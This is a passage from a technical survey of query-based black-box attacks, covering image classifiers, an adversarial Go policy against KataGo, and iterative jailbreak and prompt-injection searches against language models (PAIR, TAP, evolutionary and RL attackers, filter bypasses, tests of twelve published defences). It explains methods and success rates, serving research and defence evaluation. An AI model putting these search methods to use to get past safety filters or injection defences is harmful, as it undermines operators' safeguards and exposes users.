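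- **One value at a time.** Raising and lowering the first value by 0.01 gives confidences of 0.203 and 0.197, and 0.006 / 0.02 = 0.3. The same test on the second value gives 0.1. Four queries have found the exact gradient.
- **Random directions.** Along the direction (0.8, −0.5), the two confidences are 0.2019 and 0.1981, a slope of 0.19. Multiplying the direction by its slope gives (0.152, −0.095), which has the wrong sign for the second value. A second direction, (0.6, 1.3), has a slope of 0.31 and gives (0.186, 0.403). The average of the two is (0.169, 0.154). Both signs are now right, but the proportions are still wrong.

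In two dimensions the random method is worse for the same four queries, but it lets the attacker stop early, however many pixel values there are. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per estimate on the same Inception-v3 network. If all 268,203 slopes were equally steep, such an estimate would get only about 50.4% of the signs right, or about 2,000 more right than wrong. Moving every value slightly in its estimated direction therefore helps a little. The median attack took 11,550 queries, or about 230 such steps.

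### Random search

An attacker can also succeed without estimating the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changed a square patch at a random position by the largest amount allowed and kept the change only if the score improved. The squares shrink on a preset schedule as the search proceeds, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022). On ImageNet, the untargeted version needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best comparable earlier attack.

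Square Attack even outperformed some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. One possible reason is that it uses random search, which does not rely on gradients. A defence can shrink the gradients around an image, which misleads attacks that follow them, without making misclassified images any harder to find.

Researchers are still making these methods more efficient. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) observed that an untargeted search drifts between several wrong labels when it only lowers the classifier's confidence in the right one. They made the search commit early to the leading wrong label, which raised the success rate by up to 27 percentage points in 4,500 runs on five ImageNet classifiers. The change did not help attacks whose objective already compares the right label with the leading wrong one, or an attack that estimates gradients.

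### Searching with labels alone

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, a label-only search of the kind outlined earlier, which starts from a picture that the classifier already gets wrong. This can be random noise or, in a targeted attack, a photograph from the target class. Each round has two moves:

1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the same distance from the original picture, and check that the label is still wrong.
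2. If so, take a small step towards the original and check again. Keep the new picture only if the label is still wrong.

The picture thus moves along the decision boundary, the border between right and wrong answers, as it grows more like the original. In one example, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it toward a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, people saw only a cat, but the classifier still labeled it a Dalmatian. Getting as close to the original as the method could took far more queries, about 1.2 million per picture on ResNet-50, another standard classifier. A leading white-box attack needed 16,000 runs of the network and as many gradient calculations.

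The Boundary Attack discards every step that fails, although a failure also says something about where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures as well. Their algorithm first finds the boundary by repeatedly halving the line between the original and a misclassified picture, so ten queries locate it to about one part in a thousand. At the boundary it sends B slightly altered copies and calculates

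direction ≈ (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b,

where φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right, and δ is the size of the alteration. It then steps in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and searches for the boundary again.

In the two-value example, suppose the picture lies on the boundary and the attacker tries the directions (0.6, 0.8), (0.8, −0.6) and (−1, 0). The first two lead to a wrong label and the third to the right one, so the attacker reverses the third. The average of the three is then (0.8, 0.07), about 14 degrees from the true gradient. The attacker now has a usable direction from three yes-or-no answers, but doesn't know the gradient's steepness.

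The table shows the typical change per pixel value, as a percentage of the full range, after a given number of queries. It is based on the median results for 100 ImageNet photographs in untargeted attacks on ResNet-50.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

### How much a reply is worth

The next table lists the number of queries per picture alongside the information in each reply. The fairest comparison is among the three results from Ilyas and colleagues, because they share the same classifier, goal and limit on visible changes.

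| Each reply contains | Attack | Goal | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence for every class | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Median 11,550 (99% succeeded) |
| Top label and its confidence | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Median 49,624 (94% succeeded) |
| Top label only | Ilyas and colleagues | Chosen label | Median 2.7 million (90% succeeded) |
| Confidence for every class | Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Any wrong label | At most 384,000 (89% succeeded) |
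| Top label only | Brendel and colleagues | Any wrong label | About 1.2 million, to the smallest change it could find |
| Top label only | Chen, Jordan and Wainwright | Any wrong label | 10,000 to 15,000, to match white-box attacks |

Hiding the classifier's scores made the attack by Ilyas and colleagues over 200 times as expensive. To replace the missing score, they sent 50 noisy copies of each picture and counted how many still received the label they wanted, so each gradient estimate took 2,500 queries instead of 50. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, the price they quote for the image service Clarifai, the cost of the median attack would have risen from $28 to about $6,500.

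A better algorithm removed much of that difference within a year. However, HopSkipJump's figure of 10,000 to 15,000 queries applies to the easier, untargeted goal, and its targeted version did not match white-box attacks on ImageNet within 25,000 queries. Scores still help attackers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones and harder to defend against.

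Label-only attackers work at the boundary because replies there carry more information. A yes-or-no reply carries one bit on average if both answers are equally likely, but only about 0.011 bits if one answer comes back 999 times in 1,000. The Boundary Attack adjusts its step length so that about half of its sideways steps succeed, which keeps the average information from each reply to those steps close to one bit.

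*There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) gives limits for an attacker who wants to know, for each of n pixel values, only whether to raise or lower it. These are n unknown bits. Suppose that every reply reveals how many of the attacker's guesses are right. Such a reply has n + 1 possible values and carries at most log2(n + 1) bits, so the attacker needs at least

n / log2(n + 1)

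queries, and n queries are always enough. For Inception-v3, the minimum is about 14,900. The median attack by Ilyas and colleagues needed fewer than that in total, because it never had to get every sign right. A limit on complete knowledge of the gradient is therefore not a limit on successful attacks.

*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a minimum number of queries for a different goal, which is to match the best possible white-box attack. The minimum depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how hard it is to predict where they lie.

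A more general bound covers language models too. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) defines I as the average number of bits that one reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know. If the attacker accepts a failure probability of ε, the number of queries N satisfies, as stated in *Spore* (2026),

N ≥ log2(1/ε) / I.

For a failure probability of 0.1%, the numerator is about 10 bits. An attacker needs at least 10 queries if each reveals one bit, and about 1,000 if each reveals a hundredth of a bit. Real attacks may need many more, since the bound assumes perfect use of every reply. Like the formula for repeated tries, it also assumes the replies are independent and come from the same distribution.

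### Tests on commercial services

Ilyas and colleagues tested their method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned a varying number of labels with scores that were not probabilities. Google had not published the full list of labels. The researchers started with a photograph of a dog and altered it to look more like a photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. The final picture looked like the skiers, but the service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%. The demonstration used a single picture, so it does not give a success rate.

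Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities. Clarifai returned scores, but the researchers gave their algorithm only the name of the top result. The attack worked on the examples they published. However, these models were harder to fool than the laboratory classifiers, and most of the changes to the images were larger, sometimes leaving slightly visible noise.

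Later tests needed fewer queries, partly because attackers started with more knowledge. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes a growing body of work in which the attacker first learns from a stand-in or generative model which kinds of changes are useful, then adapts them with queries to the target. In *DP-TRAE* (2025), the attack on Baidu's image service began with changes calculated by white-box methods and succeeded on 92% of 50 pictures, many of them before the query budget ran out. *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that a score-based attack on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon Rekognition lowered the score of the correct label, sometimes to zero, within a tight query budget.

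Label-only attacks also need fewer queries than before. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a new attack on services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. In one setting on Tencent's service, the attack improved the success rate by over 44% compared with the strongest earlier method, with significantly fewer queries. In a laboratory test on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, it outperformed the same method with only 50 queries.

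Using fewer queries matters because services limit how quickly users can send them. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allowed free accounts 20 requests a minute and paid ones 10 a second by default. At those speeds, 11,550 queries would take almost ten hours on a free account and 19 minutes on a paid one, while 2.7 million would take 94 days and three days. A long search also sends many nearly identical pictures, which an operator can look for.

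Some queries may be riskier than others, for example if the operator bans accounts that submit prohibited images. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) therefore gave queries different weights and minimised the total weight instead of the number of queries. In some settings, this improved results by up to 40%.

### An adversary for KataGo

The Go experiments used replay against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any person. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when the experiments began. It combines a neural network that suggests moves with a search through possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in *visits*, the steps the search takes before each move.

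Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program by having it play repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned from the games. Because an untrained adversary would lose every game against the full program, training started with early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

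The first adversary got KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played with little or no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. They repeated the training against the repaired program. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture.

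This second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better with more search, but at 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

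The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. It learned to exploit a weakness that other Go programs share but human players do not.

#### How much access the adversary had

Wang and colleagues call their access grey-box, though not in NIST's sense. They could give KataGo's network any position and see its output, but they did not use its weights or gradients. This fits the definition of score-based black-box access. A human opponent gets much less, seeing only one move at a time in positions that arise in the game. The adversary could query the network for its probable reply in positions that existed only in the adversary's planning, and it did so during the test games as well as in training. The researchers also needed KataGo's earlier versions, which a company selling a closed program would probably not release.

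The adversary did much worse with less access. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had never trained against.

A person could apply the method to other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the trap without help from a computer. On a public Go server, he won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot unconnected with the team. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players later beat several other programs in the same way. Pelrine and these players needed only ordinary play to exploit a weakness that had taken a long machine search on a private copy to find.

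#### What retraining achieved

Lowd and Meek left open whether a retrained spam filter would withstand a new search by the attacker. Wang and colleagues examined the equivalent question for KataGo. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was being set. By May 2023, a new version using a little search won all 50 games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, using about half as much computing power as its earlier training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

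In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was KataGo's own retraining, which by then included more positions. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The third replaced the network's design with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the vulnerability.

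| Defended program | KataGo's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, ring trap | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, new "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, ring trap | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

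Retraining worked well against attacks that did not change. After the nine rounds, the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and learning to beat a known adversary took far less computing power than training a new one. But new searches kept finding variants of the attacks that looked much the same to people, though the network did not treat them as similar. The separately trained adversary in the table used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program.

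The defences did make attacks harder. That same adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, and training the adversary further did not help. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on larger collections of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely, or that the defender could keep updating the program while an adversary is learning. The adversary would then no longer have the frozen opponent that all these attacks depended on.

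Training an adversary to find such weaknesses is slow. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for game situations in which a trained program fails. It does not use gradients or train an adversary.

### Limits of the comparison with language models

The label-only attacks on classifiers start from an input that already fools the classifier and make the alteration less visible. Someone trying to jailbreak a language model has no such starting point, because finding an input that works is the whole aim. Text also can't be changed in steps as small as pixels allow, so an attacker can't exactly halve the distance between a refused request and an accepted one. Disguising a prompt injection is a closer parallel, since the attacker may already have a crude version that works and want one that people overlook.

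The query counts do not carry over either, even when the input is still a picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) tested altered pictures on three models that accept both pictures and text: GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 121 queries per picture, an older query method succeeded on at most 1% of pictures. A method that used the models' replies to decide where to make changes succeeded on between 70% and 97%, so a test with only the older method would have made the models look far less vulnerable than they were. The more successful method cost about $0.15 to $0.21 per picture.

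The Go adversary had a clear result to learn from after every game, and KataGo did not change while the adversary trained. Attackers of a language model usually have to rely on a judge to tell them whether an attempt worked, and the judge can be wrong. The operator may also add filters or replace the model during the search. Testing a classifier alone does not show how much effort such defenses add for an attacker. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that skilled people and attack algorithms can still consistently get past the safeguards of leading AI systems, but that developers have greatly increased the effort required.

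## Experiments in which the attack on a language model learns from each reply

Some attacks on language models use each reply to choose the next attempt, as attacks on image classifiers do, but they benefit less from this because text is harder to search than images.

An attacker cannot change a token slightly, the way they could change a pixel value, and has many replacements to choose from. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token string has about 640,000 variants that differ in a single token.

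The standard white-box method for such strings, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the gradient only to shortlist replacements. It then tests 512 candidates per step for 500 steps, which takes about 256,000 runs of the model. Hayase and colleagues found that the gradient adds little. They wrote a version without it that picks replacements at random and concentrates on the position where a first trial replacement helped most. This version outperformed the original GCG by about 30%.

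The starting point matters more in attacks on language models than in attacks on image classifiers. When Hayase and colleagues started with a prompt designed for the string they wanted, the model produced 28% of their 574 target strings before any search. The search succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings when it started from random tokens. With image classifiers, a different random start usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points.

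### Searching tokens with returned probabilities

Hayase and colleagues wanted the model to produce an exact harmful string, which is harder than getting it to comply with a request. Their search keeps a pool of the 128 best attack strings found so far and repeats four steps:

1. Take the best string in the pool and make 8,192 variants, each with one token changed.
2. Use a small downloaded model to estimate which 32 variants are the most promising.
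3. Score those 32 on the target, using the returned probabilities to calculate how likely the wanted string is.
4. Put each variant that beats the worst string in the pool in that string's place.

The attacker calculates each variant's score token by token and can stop as soon as the variant scores worse than everything in the pool. Stopping early cut the cost by about 30%.

Against a GPT-3.5 model, the search produced 79.6% of the target strings for at most 10 cents each and 86.0% for at most 20 cents. It nearly always worked when the target string was no longer than the 20-token attack string. Hayase and colleagues then doubled the attack string's length for 39 longer targets that the search had failed to produce, and it produced all 39 at an average cost of 41 cents. Transfer alone produced none of the strings in their tests on small open-weight models.

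The same kind of search defeated the moderation filter that OpenAI offered in early 2024. Hayase and colleagues used 20 harmful texts and 2,000 requests to find one 20-token ending that got 99.2% of 554 other texts through the filter. Without the ending, about 34% of the full set of texts had passed. Such endings look like gibberish, so they expect a filter for improbable text would catch them.

### An attacker model that rewrites its prompt

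An attacker who sees only text can instead get feedback from a second language model. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement. An attacker model receives the goal and writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge decides whether the attack succeeded. If the attack failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt.

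PAIR depends directly on replay because its attacker model uses the full history of the search, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation.

Chao and colleagues allowed at most 90 queries per request, divided into 30 separate searches of three rounds each. On Vicuna 13B, an open-weight model from 2023, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests and used an average of 10 queries per success. GCG reached 56% with 256,000 queries. PAIR succeeded on 73% of the requests against Gemini Pro and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.

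Most successes came in the first or second round. Searches of more than 50 rounds did worse because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Many short searches are therefore a better use of queries than one long one. As the attacker model, GPT-3.5 succeeded on 69% of the requests, compared with 88% for the open-weight model Mixtral. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's own safety training made it less effective.

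*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. In each round, the attacker model writes several variations of each remaining prompt. An evaluator model discards those unlikely to succeed, the target answers the rest, and the evaluator keeps the prompts with the most promising answers for the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the requests with an average of 28.8 queries, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 37.7.

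Mehrotra and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. With one variation per round instead of several, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without the step that discards weak prompts early, success stayed within 12 percentage points of the full method's rate, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Discarding those prompts moves work from the target to the attacker's computer, where the target's operator cannot log it.

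An attacker can also learn from one request to the next. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a scheduler that chooses the order in which to try 30 known attacks. After each harmful request, it updates its counts of each attack's successes and failures and uses them to order the attacks for the next request.

### Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning

Genetic algorithms were an early method in this field. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) credits Lapid and co-authors with using one to create universal jailbreak prompts, which work with many different requests. Nasr and colleagues later replaced the random mutations with a language model, which receives a selection of earlier attempts with their scores and the target's replies, then writes eight new candidates. A controller groups candidates by length and by how much they differ from the others, and keeps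 the best in each group so that a single successful idea does not displace the rest.

Nasr and colleagues had a separate critic model grade each result from 1 to 10, because success or failure alone would not guide this search until the first success. They tried two evolutionary algorithms and concluded that the choice between them made little difference.

In the reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker model could make five attempts per session and saw the reply and a score after each one. The attack also trained the model on these scores, and ran 32 sessions for every test case. Against one defence, the early attempts all failed with similarly low scores, and the attacker hardly improved. Midway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker quickly refined them into a reliable attack.

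An attacker trained on a score can also learn to raise that score in ways that reveal nothing about the defence. In one experiment, the attacker found that repeating a string many times raised its score. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

### Asking the target to compare two inputs

All these methods get their feedback from a returned probability or from another model's judgment. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, instead get it by asking the target to compare inputs. They make a random change to the current input, show the target both versions and ask which is closer to the attacker's goal. If the target picks the new version, the search continues from that version.

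Asking for a rating did not work. When the researchers asked a large open-weight model how confident it was, from 1 to 100, that a picture contained a dog, it mostly answered 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements. Asking it to compare two versions worked much better. The researchers checked its comparisons against its internal scores and found that it wrongly preferred the new version only when the two were nearly equal. It often missed real improvements, but that only slowed the search. Because a comparison can go either way, it usually gives the attacker more information than another refusal would.

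With at most 200 queries per request, the search succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Claude Sonnet 3.5, using 12.5 queries on average, and on 40% of them against Claude Sonnet 4, using 79.3. Neither model had complied with any of the requests before the search. However, the researchers started from prompts that others had already tailored to particular models, and on GPT-4 Turbo these prompts worked for 54% of the requests without any search. For prompt injections, the search raised success rates from 23–42% to 55–88%.

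Zhang, Ding and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they are better at comparing inputs. The evidence for this is mixed. With altered pictures, the attack's success rate rose from 5% on the smallest Qwen model to 47% on the largest, but only from 26% to 28% between two Llama models. In the jailbreak tests, the newer Claude Sonnet was more resistant than the older one. GPT-4o mini consistently declined to compare prompts in those tests, which left the search with no feedback to guide it.

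### Twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*

In a paper on the USENIX Security 2026 programme, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Those tests had used fixed lists of known attacks or general search methods not adapted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous conditions, because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not how difficult that was. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of the paper describing the defence, and its score used probabilities from the target. The evolutionary search could make 800 queries per scenario and, against filters, also received the filter's confidence score.

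They used reinforcement learning on four of the defences:

- **RPO** adds a specially optimised safety text to the prompt. The attack succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, and a white-box gradient attack on 96%.
- **Circuit Breakers** trains the model on examples of attacks. The attack succeeded on every request.
- **StruQ** trains the model to ignore instructions in the data it reads. The attack succeeded in every case tested.
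- **Data Sentinel** checks whether a piece of text distracts a model from repeating a secret key. The attack got past the check every time, and the target then carried out the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

The other eight defences were tested against the evolutionary search in AgentDojo, a public test environment in which an AI agent does office tasks with simulated email, calendar and chat tools. The attacker plants text in the material the agent reads, and an attack succeeds if the agent takes the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email. One of the eight, MetaSecAlign, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist such injections. A fixed attack succeeded against it in 5% of the scenarios, and the search succeeded in 96%. The table covers the other seven defences, which can be added to any model. The medians count only scenarios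 in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
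| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (second run with a dummy task) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios. A developer who tested only the fixed attack would have missed the vulnerability.

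PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would remain as resistant if someone adjusted it to raise fewer false alarms. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios when it had no information about the defence and in 95% when it had information about how the defence worked.

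According to Nasr and colleagues, defences that only change the prompt made the models no more robust. This fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting lowered the success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47% without making the agent less useful. The search ran once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs, so chance may explain part of the difference. Repeated runs would settle this and would probably raise all the rates. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and the researchers suspect several parallel searches would do better than one longer search, as Chao and colleagues found with PAIR.

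#### The human contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections one at a time and watched the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. They did not know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The contest and the evolutionary search shared 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one contestant succeeded in every one. This compares one run of the search with the best result from up to several hundred people, which favors the contestants. If 100 contestants each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 99.4% of the time. The query counts have the same bias, because a scenario counts as broken within 50 queries if any one contestant managed it, however many queries the others used.

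The result shows that the 31% of scenarios in which the search failed were breakable, but not that a typical person is a better attacker than the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

The success rate per submission was often very low. Against the GPT-5 models, it never exceeded 2.4% in the challenges for which the paper lists rates and was often below 1%, but enough people tried that even these models failed.

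### Three recent models and 7,826 requests

A later study, Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), found much lower success rates in tests of three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight models with their refusals removed. A scoring model guided each search, and five models from different companies later reviewed everything it had marked as a success. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of the five agreed.

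| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR, on about half of the requests | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

The success rate for fixed disguises, which are known tricks that nobody adapts, is a share of attempts, with six attempts per request. Even if every success was on a different request, the disguises worked on at most 1% of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Fable 5, so they are close to useless against these models.

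About half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three rounds, and the third round yielded far fewer. Franco concludes that further refinement gains the attacker little. That is true per query, but three rounds are too few to show where successes would level off. Best-of-N Jailbreaking also had its highest yield early, yet its later tries still succeeded on many more requests.

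TAP succeeded less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8 largely because Fable 5 more often gave no answer. Fable 5 returned some text to 56% of the TAP and rewording attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attempts that got an answer, the success rate was 9.7% on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. An empty reply protects the operator as well as a refusal does, and it gives the attacker even less to learn from.

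Fable 5.1 was newer than Fable 5 but did worse, mainly because a single persuasive rewording succeeded almost as often as the tree search. The size of the difference is uncertain because Franco used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1.

### Attacks under equal query budgets

TAP sends more queries than a single rewording, so its higher success rate does not show how much the feedback contributed. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference by giving 11 attacks the same number of queries to the target. Every reply counted toward that number, including refusals and replies an attack used for preparation. The table gives average success rates on 100 harmful requests against five models: two versions of Llama 3.1, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o.

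| Queries allowed | Best-of-N | PAIR | TAP | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 27% | 30% | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 38% | 37% | 45% | 92% |
| 30 | 60% | 43% | 60% | 98% |
| 100 | 79% | 54% | 72% | 99% |

TAP led Best-of-N at first, but the two were level at 30 queries and Best-of-N was ahead at 100. Which attack appears stronger therefore depends on whether a study allows 10 queries or 100. At 100 queries, Best-of-N, which makes random changes and ignores every reply, had beaten all the attacks that use a language model except ReNeLLM, in which a language model rewrites the request and places it inside another task.

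This result probably understates how much feedback can help an attack. The attacker model had only 7 billion parameters, and replacing it with another model of the same size raised PAIR's success rate from 54% to 63%. In addition, He and colleagues ran PAIR as a sequence of up to 100 refinements, although Chao and colleagues had found that long sequences get stuck and had recommended many short ones.

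ReNeLLM's low query count comes with more calls to the attacker model. On the smaller Llama model, it reached a 60% success rate with one query to the target and about 17 of these calls. PAIR needed 13 queries and 7 calls. An attacker who fears detection would choose ReNeLLM, because the target's operator sees only the queries.

On newer models, He and colleagues allowed 20 queries per request and used a different judge.

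| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed templates (CodeAttack) | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |

Adaptive search (TAP) succeeded on an average of 35% of the requests against these three newer models, and random changes (Best-of-N) on 7%. A likely reason is that random changes rely on the model being easily confused, and newer models are not. The fixed templates averaged only 18%, compared with 91% against the five older models. No existing attack was best on all three newer models. He and colleagues then combined parts of several attacks into a new one, which reached 85%, 80% and 46% on the three models. So even if every published attack has a low success rate against a model, a new attack may do better.

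### Why the results differ

One study reported success rates above 90% and another reported rates below 9%. The two studies differed in several ways, which may explain the gap.

The success rate depends heavily on the target model. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), the same attack with a limit of 80 queries succeeded on 79% of requests against Llama 3 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4. Nasr and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, some of them small, while Franco tested three of the most capable models of 2026.

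The attackers in the two studies also had different goals. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested were meant to stop prompt injections, and the planted instruction was often to do something ordinary, such as send a short email. A model can recognise such an instruction as harmful only from its source. The requests in Franco's study were harmful in themselves, and developers have trained models for years to refuse such requests. The high success rates for injections therefore do not imply that jailbreaks of the same models would succeed as often.

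The budgets differed too. With Franco's settings, TAP could send at most about 24 queries per request if it started from a single prompt. Such a low budget hides more of the weaknesses of models that are more resistant to attack. In Nasr and colleagues' scenarios without a defence, the search's successes took a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 58 on GPT-5 Mini, so the same limit would have kept more than half of the successes on Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost more than half on GPT-5 Mini.

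Judging matters mostly for jailbreaks, since AgentDojo can check whether the agent took the action. For Opus 4.8, the combined success rate for TAP and the single rewording was 10.4% when one judge on the panel was enough to count a success, 5.8% when four had to agree and 1.4% when all five did. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) cites recent comparisons with human labels in which automated judges produced many false positives. A strict panel is a reasonable response, but even the most lenient count for Opus 4.8 is far below 90%.

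A scoring model can also make a target look safer than it is by mistakenly reporting a success, which ends the search too early. In Franco's study, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the scoring model reported for PAIR on Opus 4.8. By these figures, roughly 1,800 of the 4,346 searches ended on a reply that the panel rejected, so the 7.7% success rate for PAIR is probably too low.

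Mistaking a harmless reply for a successful attack may be a less serious problem than the error rates suggest. The judge that Chao and colleagues used wrongly flagged 7% of harmless replies in a test. If each refusal had had the same 7% chance of being flagged, 90 queries would have produced a false success on nearly every request. The judge reported no successes on Claude 2, so its mistakes must have been concentrated on ambiguous replies rather than plain refusals.

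The benefit of feedback varied with the target model and the query budget. Feedback helped little against the older models once random attempts had a large budget, but it helped a lot against the newer ones with 20 queries. On Fable 5.1, a persuasive rewording with no feedback worked nearly as well as a full tree search. No study has yet varied the target, budget, feedback and judge separately, so we don't know how much each contributes to the differences in results.

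### What generous budgets can establish

A laboratory attack with a large budget can disprove a claim of safety. If a paper reports that attackers almost never get past a defence, and a search then gets past it in 95% of scenarios, the claim is wrong for that kind of attacker. This holds even if the attacker had unusual advantages, as long as the claim did not exclude those advantages.

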